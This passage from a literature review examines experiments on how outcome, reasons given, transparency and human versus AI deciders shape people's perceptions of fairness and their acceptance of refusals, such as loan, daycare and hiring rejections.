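| 18 scenario comparisons | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 9 classroom comparisons | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| National sample | 0.02 | 0.42 |

The national sample of 1,001 adults read about a local ban on begging, which was a controversial issue in Sweden at the time. In some versions a referendum had decided the matter, and in others the municipal council had. The referendum again had no detectable effect.

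Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome's effect as consistently about twice as strong as the procedure's. That is true of the comparisons in which the procedure raised acceptance most, such as the one with the repeated vote. Across all 27 comparisons, the average effect is 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure, a ratio of nearly eight. This ratio is somewhat too high because a few procedures lowered acceptance, which offset increases from others. Ignoring the direction of the effects raises the procedure's average to 0.055 and lowers the ratio to six.

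Path B was significant in every comparison and averaged 0.42, so earlier researchers were right that people who think a process is fair are more willing to accept its result. Path A averaged only 0.12. The researchers also found no interaction between perceived fairness and outcome, although Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review gave them reason to expect one.

The 27 comparisons come from twelve rounds of data collection, and some share participants, so they are not independent confirmations. Most participants were aged 16 to 19, but the adults reacted similarly. In six of the later experiments everyone got the same decision, so winners and losers already held different opinions.

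The ratio is also of limited use to an authority. A municipality cannot satisfy both the people who want religious symbols banned and those who want them allowed, and a bank cannot lend to everyone who wants a loan. Once a bank has decided whom to refuse, it can only choose how to treat them, so the relevant figure is the effect of that treatment alone. Even a small effect may justify the effort if the bank only has to rewrite a letter.

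### Public policies and personal refusals

*Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (Arnesen, 2017) reports experiments on political decisions in two surveys of the general population. People again found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way. Whether citizens had influence over the decision generally made no difference.

*Matter of Life or Death*, a survey experiment with 1,243 participants in Finland, tested the effect of giving reasons, which neither Arnesen nor Esaiasson and colleagues varied. Participants read about a parliamentary decision on euthanasia, and the researchers randomly varied the result, who took part and whether the account included arguments for the decision. The result had the largest effect on how legitimate the decision seemed. Involving experts and citizens also made it seem more legitimate. Giving reasons did not, and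 may have widened the gap between people who got their preferred result and those who did not. One possible explanation is that people on the losing side of a moral question try to rebut the other side's arguments.

All of these were policy decisions that affected many people, whereas Ms Doyle's refusal concerns only her. *Realpolitik versus fair process* (Leung, Tong and Lind, 2007) suggests that this difference matters. In three studies of group-level decisions, the outcome for the group influenced people's support for the decision more than perceived fairness did. Leung, Tong and Lind contrast this with the usual finding for decisions about individuals. Perceived fairness still mattered more when people judged the authority itself. On this view, Ms Doyle might care more about procedure than the residents of a municipality do, because her refusal is also a judgment of her in particular.

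Esaiasson and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to individual decisions. But they point out that many laboratory experiments on such decisions also found far larger effects from the outcome than from the procedure, which the experimenters reported only to show that participants had noticed whether they won or lost. The contrast that Leung and colleagues draw also concerns perceived fairness (path B), so it doesn't show that an institution can change those perceptions. In Esaiasson's 2010 experiments, which did concern individual refusals, the official's actual conduct mattered much less than how fair people thought it was. The weak link between conduct and perception therefore isn't limited to public policy, although its strength in a loan refusal is still unknown.

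### An AI that allocates garden plots

Esch and colleagues tested the same question with decisions that an AI system supposedly made about individuals. Their 929 participants were close to representative of the German population in age, gender and education. Each went through four situations in which the system allocated work tasks, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places.

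The researchers took some trouble to make the system seem real. Participants chose a username and believed at first that they were in a group with 40 others. In each situation, they answered three questions about their preferences and circumstances, then waited while the other members of the group supposedly finished. Before the result came, they saw one of three screens:

- **Low transparency:** an empty placeholder.
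- **Balanced transparency:** a short list of the factors that the system considered. For tasks at work, these were the desired task, experience and qualifications, and preferred style of working, which the system weighed against available capacity and the requirements of each position.
- **High transparency:** a longer description of the optimisation algorithm, with a diagram of a neural network and a table of what the other participants supposedly wanted.

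Participants then learned whether they had got what they asked for. Each received two favourable and two unfavourable results, in random order. The researchers expected the balanced screen to work best, because an empty screen explains nothing and a technical one may overwhelm people. They also expected it to help most after unfavourable results.

Neither prediction held. Getting the preferred result raised acceptance by 0.69 points on a five-point scale, and the outcome was the strongest single predictor of every reaction measured. A favorable outcome even raised ratings of the procedure by 0.83 points (path C), although the procedure was the same whether participants won or lost.

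The researchers assessed transparency with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

The Bayes factor for an effect of transparency on acceptance was about 0.003, so the data were about 330 times as probable if transparency had no effect. The Bayes factor for the idea that transparency helps more after a bad result was about 0.013, so the data were about 77 times as probable if that idea was wrong. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a Bayes factor of 0.2 or less as conclusive evidence against an effect. A conventional significance test could not have supported this conclusion, because an effect can fail to reach significance when a study is too small to detect it.

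The probability that transparency works depends on both the Bayes factor and what someone believed beforehand. If a reader initially thought an effect ten times as likely as no effect, the data would lower her odds to 10 × 0.003 = 0.03, a probability of about 3%.

The result also depends on which effect sizes the researchers considered plausible before they saw the data. If they allow for very large effects, the hypothesis that transparency has an effect predicts a wide range of results, and a small real effect can look like evidence of no effect. Esch and colleagues used their software's default assumptions, and their summary of results gives no estimate of the size of transparency's overall effect. Their data are strong evidence against a large benefit from these screens, but weaker evidence against a small one.

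Participants who thought a task suited a machine considered their results fairer than participants who thought it suited a human did. Among people who got a bad result, this difference was largest for those who had seen the technical screen. The effect of transparency on some fairness judgments may therefore have depended on how people viewed the task, but the researchers found no such pattern for acceptance.

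Unlike a refusal letter, the screens appeared before participants knew the result, so they could not give the reasons for it. The balanced screen gave a general rule, like the letter telling Ms Doyle that her bank considers income and debts. Participants also learned little new from it, because it listed the facts they had just entered. Someone who saw the empty placeholder could have guessed most of the same factors. Esch and colleagues acknowledge that they explained how the system decided but not why it reached a particular result, and other researchers have found that individual reasons can help.

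Participants also knew that the kindergarten allocations were hypothetical, and many presumably had no child who needed a place. Real stakes might make people study an explanation more closely, but they might equally make the outcome matter more.

### Seminar topics and a qualification for online workers

*AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with real allocations, in which 329 students in 39 courses at a German university ranked the presentation or project topics they wanted. Students in some courses were told that an AI would allocate the topics, and students in the others that the lecturer would, but the same algorithm allocated them in every course. In about half of the courses, the lecturer also said that the process was fair.

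Neither that assurance nor the supposed decision-maker had a detectable effect on perceived fairness, trust, satisfaction or outrage. The Bayes factor for the assurance's effect on perceived fairness was 0.19, so the data were about five times as probable if the assurance had no effect as if it had one. This is much weaker evidence than in the experiment with the garden plots. Saying "the process is fair" also explains little, because, like a placebic letter, it gives the recipient nothing to check.

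Students who considered their topic favourable reacted much better on all four measures. But the researchers did not assign good and bad topics at random. They asked students after the allocation how favourable their topic was, and annoyance with the process may have led some students to rate their topic lower. The study also did not measure acceptance, and a dull seminar topic is a milder disappointment than a refused loan.

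An older experiment, reported in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020), used a decision that participants had more reason to care about. In early 2019, the researchers recruited 590 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a platform for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of the 579 who passed an attention check. Some tasks there, often better paid, are open only to workers with a "Master" qualification. Participants read about a new algorithm for awarding it, submitted their worker ID and were told that they had passed or failed. The researchers had assigned these results at random, and told participants so at the end.

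People who failed rated the algorithm 1.04 points less fair on a seven-point scale. The researchers also varied whether the algorithm had similar error rates across groups. The biased version misjudged 10.7% of women and 2.6% of men, and its error rates also differed widely by race and age. Telling participants this lowered their ratings by only 0.41 points, less than half the effect of their own failure.

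Transparency had no overall effect, and it lowered ratings of the biased algorithm. Wang and colleagues suggest that publishing accuracy figures may lead people to expect a fairer process. Together, transparency and the other features of how the algorithm was built and used explained less than 1% of the variation in perceived fairness. However, participants in the transparent condition read only that the organisation published details of the algorithm online, not the details themselves. The researchers accept that this may have been too weak a test. Like the study of seminar topics, theirs measured perceived fairness, not acceptance.

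The three research groups used different scales, but dividing each effect by the length of its scale makes the effects roughly comparable. This table gives the difference between people who got the result they wanted and those who did not.

| | Rating of fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Esaiasson and colleagues, average of 27 comparisons | 23% of the scale | 33% of the scale |
| Esch and colleagues, garden plots and other allocations | 21% | 17% |
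| Wang and colleagues, qualification for online workers | 17% | Not measured |

The outcome affects fairness ratings by a similar amount whether a referendum, a council or an algorithm supposedly made the decision. This effect can mislead any institution that surveys people to find out whether its system is fair. Suppose two banks use the same procedure and send the same letters, but the first approves 90% of applicants and the second 50%. If the outcome shifts ratings of the procedure by 0.83 points, as in the German experiment, the first bank will score 0.4 × 0.83 = 0.33 points higher. Similarly, if a bank compares its scores before and after introducing a better letter, and its approval rate has changed in between, the difference will partly reflect the approval rate.

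## Which explanations change how a refusal is judged

Participants in the garden-plot experiment saw the screens before the result, so the screens could not explain it as a refusal letter can. Henning and Langenbach compared the kinds of reasons such a letter might give. Their 4,250 participants matched the German population aged 18 to 69 in age, gender and education. A journal version of the study appeared in 2026.

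Each participant read about three people whose applications public authorities had refused: an asylum seeker from Afghanistan who wanted to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place within walking distance of her home, and a graduate in business psychology who wanted to enter a master's programme in psychology. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one kind of reason and one kind of decision-maker for all three refusal letters. An official named Meyer signed the letter in the human version, while the automated version was unsigned and stated that no human had taken part in the decision.

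These are the five daycare letters, slightly reworded:

| Version | Letter to the mother |
|---|---|
| No reason | Unfortunately, we cannot offer your child a place at a bilingual daycare centre. |
| Placebic | The refusal, then: We allocate places under the applicable regulations. |
| General rule | The refusal, then: We allocate places according to the capacity of the centres you chose, so that your child has care near home from the date you want. |
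| Counterfactual | The refusal and the general rule, then: If you had considered bilingual centres further from home, we could have made you an offer. |
| Causal | The refusal and the general rule, then: We could not make you an offer because the bilingual centres you named have no free places. |

The next table shows the gain in rated fairness over the letter without a reason, in points on a seven-point scale, across all three cases.

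| Reason | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Placebic | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Causal | 0.82 | 1.22 |

For automated decisions, the general rule accounts for 0.48 points of the causal letter's gain, and the sentence about the case adds the other 0.74. The total gain of 1.22 points is 20% of the scale's six-point range. That is about as large as the effect of winning rather than losing in the experiments on outcomes, which changed recipients' fairness ratings by 17% to 23% of the scale. The comparison is rough, because the letters were rated by onlookers, who lose nothing and may be easier to persuade. Even with the best reasons, automated refusals averaged only about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale, compared with 2.7 for those without a reason.

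### Where the three cases differ

Overall, the causal and counterfactual letters did equally well, within the margin of error, but the results were less consistent across individual cases. This table combines human and automated decisions.

| Reason | Daycare place | Move to another centre | Master's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebic | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| General rule | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
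| Counterfactual | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Causal | 1.46 | 0.63 | 0.96 |

In the daycare case the causal letter was clearly better, perhaps because the counterfactual letter sounds like a reproach to the mother for her choice of centres. In the asylum seeker's case the counterfactual letter had the highest ratings, although its lead over the causal letter could be due to chance. The authority told him that it would have approved the move if his wife or minor child lived in Hamburg instead of his sister, which he can't act on. So a counterfactual apparently doesn't have to be useful to make a refusal seem fairer. It may be enough that it shows where the authority draws the line.

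The general rule did little to improve how people judged the decision to refuse the master's applicant. Henning and Langenbach suggest that it was too long, since it was much longer than the other two rules. Another possible reason is that the applicant seemed to meet it. The rule mentioned a grade limit of 2.10, and she had 1.90, which is a better grade in Germany. Nothing else in that letter explained what she lacked, whereas the causal and counterfactual letters mentioned that she had only 8 credit points in physiological and biological psychology. If readers compared the two grades, the general rule may have made a correct refusal look like a mistake. Ms Doyle might react similarly to a general rule saying that her bank considers income and debts, if she thinks her income is high enough.

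The master's case also counts against the idea that people simply reward longer letters, because the longest rule produced the smallest gain.

### The gap between human and automated decisions

When given no reason, participants rated an automated refusal 0.58 points less fair than the same refusal from an official. The causal letter raised ratings of automated refusals by 0.39 points more than ratings of human ones, which narrowed the gap to 0.19 points. The counterfactual letter narrowed it to 0.21 points. The placebic reason and the general rule did not change the gap by more than chance could explain.

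With individual reasons, the remaining gap was less than 0.1 points for the master's programme but 0.26 to 0.36 points for the daycare place. Henning and Langenbach describe the gap as closed in the cases where it was no longer statistically significant. For the asylum seeker, however, the estimates were still about 0.2 points, and a gap of that size might have been significant in a larger sample.

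One plausible reason for the narrowing is that people assume an official has looked at the file but don't assume the same of a program. A letter that mentions facts of the case is evidence that the program used them, though not proof, because a letter can mention facts that played no part in the decision.

The experiment also used decisions with a few clear criteria, so one short sentence could truthfully give the cause. Henning and Langenbach acknowledge that they did not test discretionary decisions or systems that rely on correlations. A bank whose program combines hundreds of variables may be unable to explain a refusal both briefly and truthfully.

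### Empty reasons

Placebic reasons, which don't actually explain the decision, improved judgments of automated decisions about a quarter as much as causal reasons did, and judgments of human decisions nearly half as much. When an official refused the master's applicant, simply citing the regulations worked as well as giving the actual reason.

In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues studied placebic reasons in everyday requests and attributed their effect to mindlessness, meaning that people respond to the form of a reason without examining its content. Henning and Langenbach mention a different explanation for public authorities, which is that referring to regulations can emphasize the authority's claim that it did not act arbitrarily. If mindlessness is the full explanation, the effect should disappear when people read carefully, as someone who has just lost a daycare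 place probably does. If the reference to regulations works as an assurance, its effect should depend on whether the reader trusts the authority.

Experiments on placebic explanations from machines have had mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises several. In one, placebic explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when people thought they came from a machine. In another, they made human content moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. In a third, however, they strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier. Henning and Langenbach's figures are higher for officials (0.39) than for automated systems (0.30), but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

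Ratings are also a poor measure of what people have learned. *Beyond Satisfaction* gave people explanations of chess puzzles and then tested them. Those given explanations they could act on did significantly better than those given placebic ones.

### Reasons that a person can act on

Olckers, Vidler and Walsh (2022), in *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?*, surveyed 141 people who had recently applied for jobs through an Australian website. Asked in an open question what an explanation should contain, 53% wanted to know why they had failed and 27% wanted to know how to improve. When they could choose only one item from a list, the most popular choice (39%) was how their profile would need to change. Thirteen people asked for the truth, honesty or the "real reason", which suggests that they had previously received letters with empty explanations. The survey went to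 nearly 13,000 people, so the few who answered may have been unusually annoyed about rejections.

The explanations people want can differ from those that change their judgment. *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, by Langer and Valera, describes a 2024 test of which explanations change judgment. The 138 participants imagined that they wanted to buy a house and that AI systems at five banks had rejected their loan applications. One bank gave no reason. Two gave a cause, which was either insufficient income or an insufficient bank balance. The other two gave advice on improving the applicant's chances next time, which was either to have 10% more income or to ask for 10% less money. The table shows the average ratings on five-point scales, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

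| Letter | Can act on it | Decision is fair | Explanation is adequate | Bank is attractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 1.71 | 2.08 | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| Cause (average of two letters) | 3.12 | 2.97 | 2.90 | 2.72 |
| Advice to raise income | 3.55 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.20 |
| Advice to borrow less | 3.94 | 3.37 | 3.35 | 3.00 |

Stating a cause raised the fairness rating by 0.89 points, and giving advice instead raised it by a further 0.32 on average, so most of the benefit came from having any specific reason. Participants found it easier to borrow less than to earn more, but they liked the bank less for suggesting it. Langer and Valera think this is because people ask for a certain amount for a reason, and a smaller loan would not give them what they need.

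The advice also contained more information than the causes, since it included a figure. Langer and Valera accept that participants may have valued the insight into the system more than the chance to act. The asylum seeker's letter supports this reading, because it gave him insight without any means of acting on it. One of the letters stating a cause also mentioned the bank balance by mistake, instead of the size of the loan, so the researchers could not compare cause and advice on the same fact for that pair.

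A more general problem is that every participant saw all five letters. A real applicant usually gets one letter and has no better one to compare it with, so Langer and Valera's differences may be larger than a bank would see. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) found in three experiments on algorithmic decisions that the style of explanation mattered mainly when people saw several styles. People then disliked explanations that pointed to similar past cases, especially compared with explanations of what would have had to be different to change the decision. According to the review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), there were no substantial differences when participants saw only one style.

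In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems. A system that promised a "meaningful explanation" was 12.8 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Reducing wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants raised a system's chance of being chosen by 28.5 points. The result shows that people want explanations when they can compare systems, but nobody in the experiment read an explanation or received a rejection.

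Henning and Langenbach avoided this problem, because each of their participants saw only one kind of reason. So did Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*. They told 397 people that a finance company had refused somebody a loan, then gave them one of four amounts of information:

| Information | Explanation is adequate | System is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.71 | 3.01 |
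| Factors considered, with the applicant's details | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| The same, with the factors ranked by importance | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| The same, with three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 |

The list of factors made no significant difference on its own. The counterfactuals made the explanation seem more adequate, but did not raise trust significantly above its level with the ranking. This may be partly because the explanations disclosed things people disliked. For example, one participant objected that the system considered gender. Schoeffer and colleagues did not ask whether the decision was fair, so their results concern the quality of the explanation more than the refusal.

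In a 2023 study cited by Henning and Langenbach, Grimmelikhuijsen found that giving a causal explanation can make an automated system seem more trustworthy than giving none. Dodge and colleagues compared several styles of explanation in 2019, but Schoeffer and colleagues note that neither Dodge's team nor Binns and colleagues found a single best one.

### Explaining who got the job

A refusal often means that somebody else did better, and an employer can explain it by describing that person. *Rejected by an AI?* (2025) reports an experiment on this kind of explanation with 921 Austrians of working age. Participants imagined that they had applied for a job as a senior marketing manager and gone through an unpleasant interview with overly personal questions. Either an AI chatbot or a human recruiter had conducted the interview and selected the candidates. Half of the participants read a rejection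 letter that gave no reason. The others read that the leading candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience and had worked in senior management and in the industry.

This table shows how willing participants were to recommend the company, on a five-point scale:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.49 | 1.86 |
| Human recruiter | 1.75 | 1.94 |

The explanation reduced the recruiter's advantage from 0.26 to 0.08 points. After a rejection by the AI, it also raised ratings of the outcome's fairness by 0.34 points, of the process by 0.40 and of personal treatment by 0.55. After a rejection by a recruiter, it did not significantly change how fair the outcome seemed. The pattern was the same in the German experiment with public authorities, although in this experiment participants imagined being rejected themselves.

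The ratings were all low, with no group averaging above 2.32 on any question. The interview was deliberately bad, and the explanation did not address that. Comparisons with the winner can also do harm that these questions would not detect. Olckers and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which applicants who saw their test scores next to those of successful candidates thought the process fairer but thought less of themselves.

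### True reasons and useless advice

Employers and banks rarely have time to write individual letters, but language models can write them quickly. For example, *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives a model the person's profile and the three facts that most influenced a prediction, and prompts it to write an explanation for that person.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tests whether people who are refused could succeed by acting on explanations from 20 language models. The refusals are based on seven sets of rules, including the American rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. Gemma-4-12B's explanation mentioned only the assets. It was accurate, but if the family reduces its assets and applies again,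 it will be refused again because of the home.

Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a refusal, leaving aside what the person is applying for. Let C be the facts in the letter that she could change without applying for something else. The letter gives useful advice if some change to the facts in C will reverse the decision, which is true if and only if C contains at least one fact from every R. For the family, R₁ = {assets} and R₂ = {home}, so C = {assets} fails because it contains nothing from R₂, while C = {assets, home} succeeds.

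In six of the seven sets of rules, when a refusal had two or more such reasons, mentioning only one was almost never enough. Among 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason for these refusals, 37% gave the applicant no way to succeed. The most capable commercial models did much better, giving usable explanations for 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons. Most of the weaker models improved when asked to list every rule that led to the refusal.

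For some applicants there is no useful advice to give. Under the three benefit programmes, facts that people cannot reasonably change were enough to decide 45% to 86% of the refusals that had several reasons. (These percentages give equal weight to every possible combination of facts, so they don't describe actual applicants.)

Arunkumar did not measure how people react to the explanations. But Langer and Valera's participants could not check whether 10% more income would get them the loan, so they would presumably have rated useless advice as highly as good advice. Langer and Valera warn that someone who follows the advice and is refused again may react especially badly, which an experiment that ends minutes after the letter cannot detect.

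Automated letters may also differ between applicants for bad reasons. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a hiring system that rejects two equally qualified candidates. The candidate with a typically White man's name gets a specific reason and encouragement to try again, while the one with a Black woman's name gets a single vague sentence. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, automated decisions with a causal letter scored 0.92 points higher than those with a placebic one. If that difference carries over, an employer could make identical decisions about two groups and still seem much less fair to one of them.

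### Why the garden-plot experiment found no effect

Esch and colleagues found strong evidence that their screens made no difference, whereas the experiments with letters found clear gains. The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Information | When | Whose refusal | Perceived fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henning and Langenbach, causal and counterfactual letters | Facts of the case | With the refusal | Someone else's | Large gain |
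| Henning and Langenbach, general rule | Criteria | With the refusal | Someone else's | Small gain |
| Langer and Valera | Cause or advice | With the refusal | Own, imagined | Large gain |
| *Rejected by an AI?* | Winners' qualifications | With the refusal | Own, imagined | Moderate gain after an AI decision |
| Esch and colleagues | Factors or technical description | Before the result | Own, simulated | No effect |
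| Wang and colleagues, online workers | Notice that details were public | Before the result | Own, apparently real | No effect |

The choice between measuring fairness and measuring acceptance cannot explain the disagreement. Esch and colleagues measured both and found no effect on either.

The results don't differ only because Henning and Langenbach's participants judged other people's refusals, either. Langer and Valera's participants, and those in the Austrian experiment, imagined their own and still responded to explanations. But imagining a refusal is easier than experiencing one. The online workers believed that an algorithm had really failed them, and Esch and colleagues' participants had at least entered their own preferences and waited for an answer. Nobody lost anything in the experiments that found gains. In Esaiasson's Swedish studies, people who disliked a decision gave the procedure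 less credit, which is a reason to expect smaller gains among people with a real loss. There is a slight hint of this in the German data too, as parents rated the daycare refusal 0.15 points less fair than other participants did, though this doesn't show that the letters worked less well on them.

The difference between individual and general information is the best-supported explanation for the disagreement, because Henning and Langenbach varied it at random within one experiment and kept everything else the same. It explains much of the disagreement, but probably not all. In their experiment, stating a general rule still raised ratings of automated decisions by 0.48 points, or 8% of the scale. An effect of that size would be about 0.3 points on Esch and colleagues' five-point scale, and they should have detected it with 929 participants. It may not have appeared because people learned little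 new from the short screen, whereas they did from the letters. The effect of Henning and Langenbach's general rule also varied a lot between cases and was close to zero for the master's programme.

Timing might account for the rest. People look harder for causes after something has gone badly, so the same explanation could matter more after a refusal than before it. None of these experiments varied the timing, and their results cannot separate its effect from that of the content, because the reason for a particular refusal can only come after the decision. A general rule can come before or after, so an experimenter could show the same rule to some people before the result and to others afterwards, and see whether only the second group responds.

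It is also unclear how much individual reasons increase acceptance, because none of the experiments with letters measured this directly. The path model allows a rough estimate. The causal letter raised perceived fairness by 20% of the scale, and the average effect of perceived fairness on acceptance in the Swedish experiments was 0.42. Multiplying the two gives 0.084, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. That would be roughly a quarter of the outcome's effect on acceptance in those experiments. Both figures are probably too high for Ms Doyle, because the first comes from onlookers and the second assumes that perceived fairness affects acceptance and never the reverse.

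## Whether a human decides, and whether the decision can be contested

Besides writing a better letter, Ms Doyle's bank could have an employee decide her application or check the program's decision, and it could let her appeal. These changes cost more than rewriting a letter, so it matters whether they do more to make a refusal seem fair.

### Human and algorithmic deciders

Much of the research on who decides comes from personnel management. Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2026) combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants in *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*. In a typical study, everyone reads about the same job application, but some are told that a person made the decision and others that an algorithm did. The researchers expressed each difference in reactions as a correlation, which is negative if people reacted worse to the algorithm.

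| Reaction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Fairness | −0.13 |
| Procedural justice | −0.14 |
| Interactional justice | −0.21 |
| Trust | −0.20 |
| Attractiveness of the employer | −0.16 |
| Intention to pursue the job | −0.12 |
| All reactions together | −0.13 |

With two groups of equal size, a correlation r corresponds to a difference of 2r ÷ √(1 − r²) standard deviations. The fairness correlation of −0.13 therefore corresponds to a difference of 2 × (−0.13) ÷ √(1 − 0.0169) = −0.26 standard deviations. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the algorithm's fairness rating is about 0.4 points lower than the person's. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, a causal letter raised the rating of an automated refusal by about three times as much.

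The correlations vary widely around their averages. After allowing for sampling error, the correlations for all reactions still had a standard deviation of about 0.19 within studies and 0.13 between them, or √(0.19² + 0.13²) = 0.23 in total. If they are normally distributed around −0.13, about 29% of them are above zero, meaning that people reacted better to the algorithm, so an experiment with that result is not very surprising.

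Moritz and colleagues looked for the source of this variation and found that it made no significant difference whether the algorithm conducted interviews or screened applications, or whether the decision affected the participants themselves. They did not compare people who got what they wanted with people who were refused, and they reported no average for acceptance.

### Bad news from an unemotional decider

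*For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) compared winners with losers in six experiments with 2,794 participants. In the first, 177 students in Asia imagined being interns who disagreed with another intern about who deserved a job offer and the credit for a project. In the second, 421 American adults imagined a similar dispute with a colleague over a bonus. Either a personnel manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute. Participants then rated how fair, unbiased and impartial the decider was. The table shows how many points higher they rated the AI than the manager on a seven-point scale.

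| | Participant won | Participant lost |
|---|---|---|
| Interns | −0.23 | 0.72 |
| Employees | −0.31 | 0.53 |

Among winners, the differences between the AI's and the manager's ratings could be due to chance, but losers clearly thought the AI was fairer than the manager. Losing lowered the manager's rating by 1.84 points in the first experiment and 2.35 in the second, but lowered the AI's by only 0.89 and 1.51.

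Two further experiments concerned an employee who had caused a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. When the penalty was immediate dismissal, participants thought the AI was fairer than the manager, and this made them more willing to accept the decision. They showed no such preference when the penalty was a three-month suspension or when there was no penalty. Choi and Chao preregistered the second experiment, which repeated the first with 638 people outside the United States.

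To find out why, Choi and Chao gave 218 students a test of how fast they could click on dots. Every student had to do five more rounds after the practice round because either an AI or a research assistant had supposedly judged it "unsatisfactory". Students thought the AI was less emotional and therefore fairer, and those who thought their judge was fairer scored higher in the final round. Choi and Chao conclude that perceived fairness made students try harder. However, students answered the fairness questions after the final round, so those who had just done well may have been in a more forgiving mood.

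In the last experiment, 1,092 people imagined being refused a bonus by a manager or an AI. Some of those refused by an AI also read that algorithms can learn to copy the biases of human managers. Chao and Choi (2026), writing for managers, report that people given this reminder reacted the same way to an AI as to a human. The published figures support a weaker claim. The AI's fairness rating was 0.29 points higher than the manager's without the reminder and 0.16 points higher with it. The reminder seems to have removed a little under half of the gap, but with a sample of this size, even that 0.13-point reduction could be due to chance.

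The AI's lead was also smaller in this experiment than in the earlier one about a bonus, where it was 0.53 points. Choi and Chao had changed the scenario so that the manager and the AI both relied on the company's written policies. Some of the AI's earlier lead may have come from participants' belief that it had learned from more cases, although the two samples also differed in other ways.

Unlike most research on the subject, these experiments measured acceptance. In the last one, participants saw the AI as fairer, and this difference corresponded to about 0.2 points more acceptance. The same doubt about cause and effect applies here as to path B in the Swedish experiments.

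### Why the findings disagree

Part of the disagreement disappears when accepted and rejected applicants are considered separately. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports eleven studies of consumers whose applications succeeded or failed. People were less pleased to be accepted by an algorithm than by a human, apparently because they found it easier to take personal credit for a human's approval. Whether a human or an algorithm decided made less difference when they were rejected. As in Choi and Chao's results, algorithms compared better with humans when they refused people than when they accepted them, but the two sets of experiments differ on whether people respond more favorably to a refusal from an algorithm than to one from a human.

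Choi and Chao suggest that this depends on what people have at stake, since the employees in their scenarios stood to lose standing they already had, whereas applicants hope to gain something new. On this view, Ms Doyle is in the applicants' position and would not be especially grateful to hear that a program had refused her.

A school experiment in China fits poorly with that explanation. In *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026) asked 250 pupils, aged 13 on average, to imagine losing four points out of ten on a mathematics exercise. These pupils were also losing something within an existing relationship, yet they thought the deduction fairer and accepted it more readily when their regular teacher made it than when an AI did. Telling pupils why they had lost the points widened the difference in perceived fairness, whereas individual reasons narrowed it in Henning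 and Langenbach's experiment. The evidence is weak because each of the four versions went to a single school class, so one class's liking for its mathematics teacher could have produced the result.

The wording of the questions probably matters more. Two of Choi and Chao's three questions asked whether the decider was unbiased and impartial, which people expect a machine to be. Half of Henning and Langenbach's fairness rating was about how the authority had treated the applicant. People expect machines to do badly at considerate treatment, and the meta-analysis found its largest gap there (−0.21 for interactional justice). The same person could think a program was less biased than an official but treated her worse.

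The scenarios also gave people different reasons to distrust the human. A manager who settles a dispute between two colleagues may have a favourite, so the loser can easily suspect bias that they would not suspect in an AI. An official who allocates daycare places has usually never met the parents, so they have less reason to suspect favouritism. Choi and Chao's first scenarios mentioned that the AI would consider each person's past behaviour at work, which may have eased the common worry that a machine ignores the individual. Nobody seems to have varied these features separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

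The bank can't rely on a human decider to make a refusal seem fairer. On average, human decisions seem slightly fairer, but they can seem less fair when people suspect the human of taking sides. The two studies here that measured acceptance, one among employees and one among pupils, had opposite results.

Chao and Choi warn employers against exploiting the AI's apparent impartiality to get people to accept unfair outcomes. They recommend giving people clear explanations, human review and a formal way to appeal.

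### Decisions shared by a human and an AI

In many institutions, a program recommends a decision and an employee makes it, or the program decides and an employee checks some of the results. *Procedural Justice and The Limits Of Explanations In Human-AI Decision-Making* (Merz, Shollo and Hopf, 2026) found that people liked this combination less than full automation. The online experiment, with 224 people, compared ethically sensitive decisions made by a human, by an AI or by both together, with and without an explanation.

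Participants rated shared decisions lowest for procedural justice, below even decisions made by the AI alone. Explanations raised the ratings in all three arrangements, but shared decisions still rated lowest. Differences in perceived benevolence, or how well-meaning the decider seemed, largely explained the pattern. Merz and colleagues think people are uncomfortable when it is unclear how a human and an AI have worked together, and call this discomfort "hybrid dysphoria". The experiment measured perceived procedural justice but not whether people accepted the decisions.

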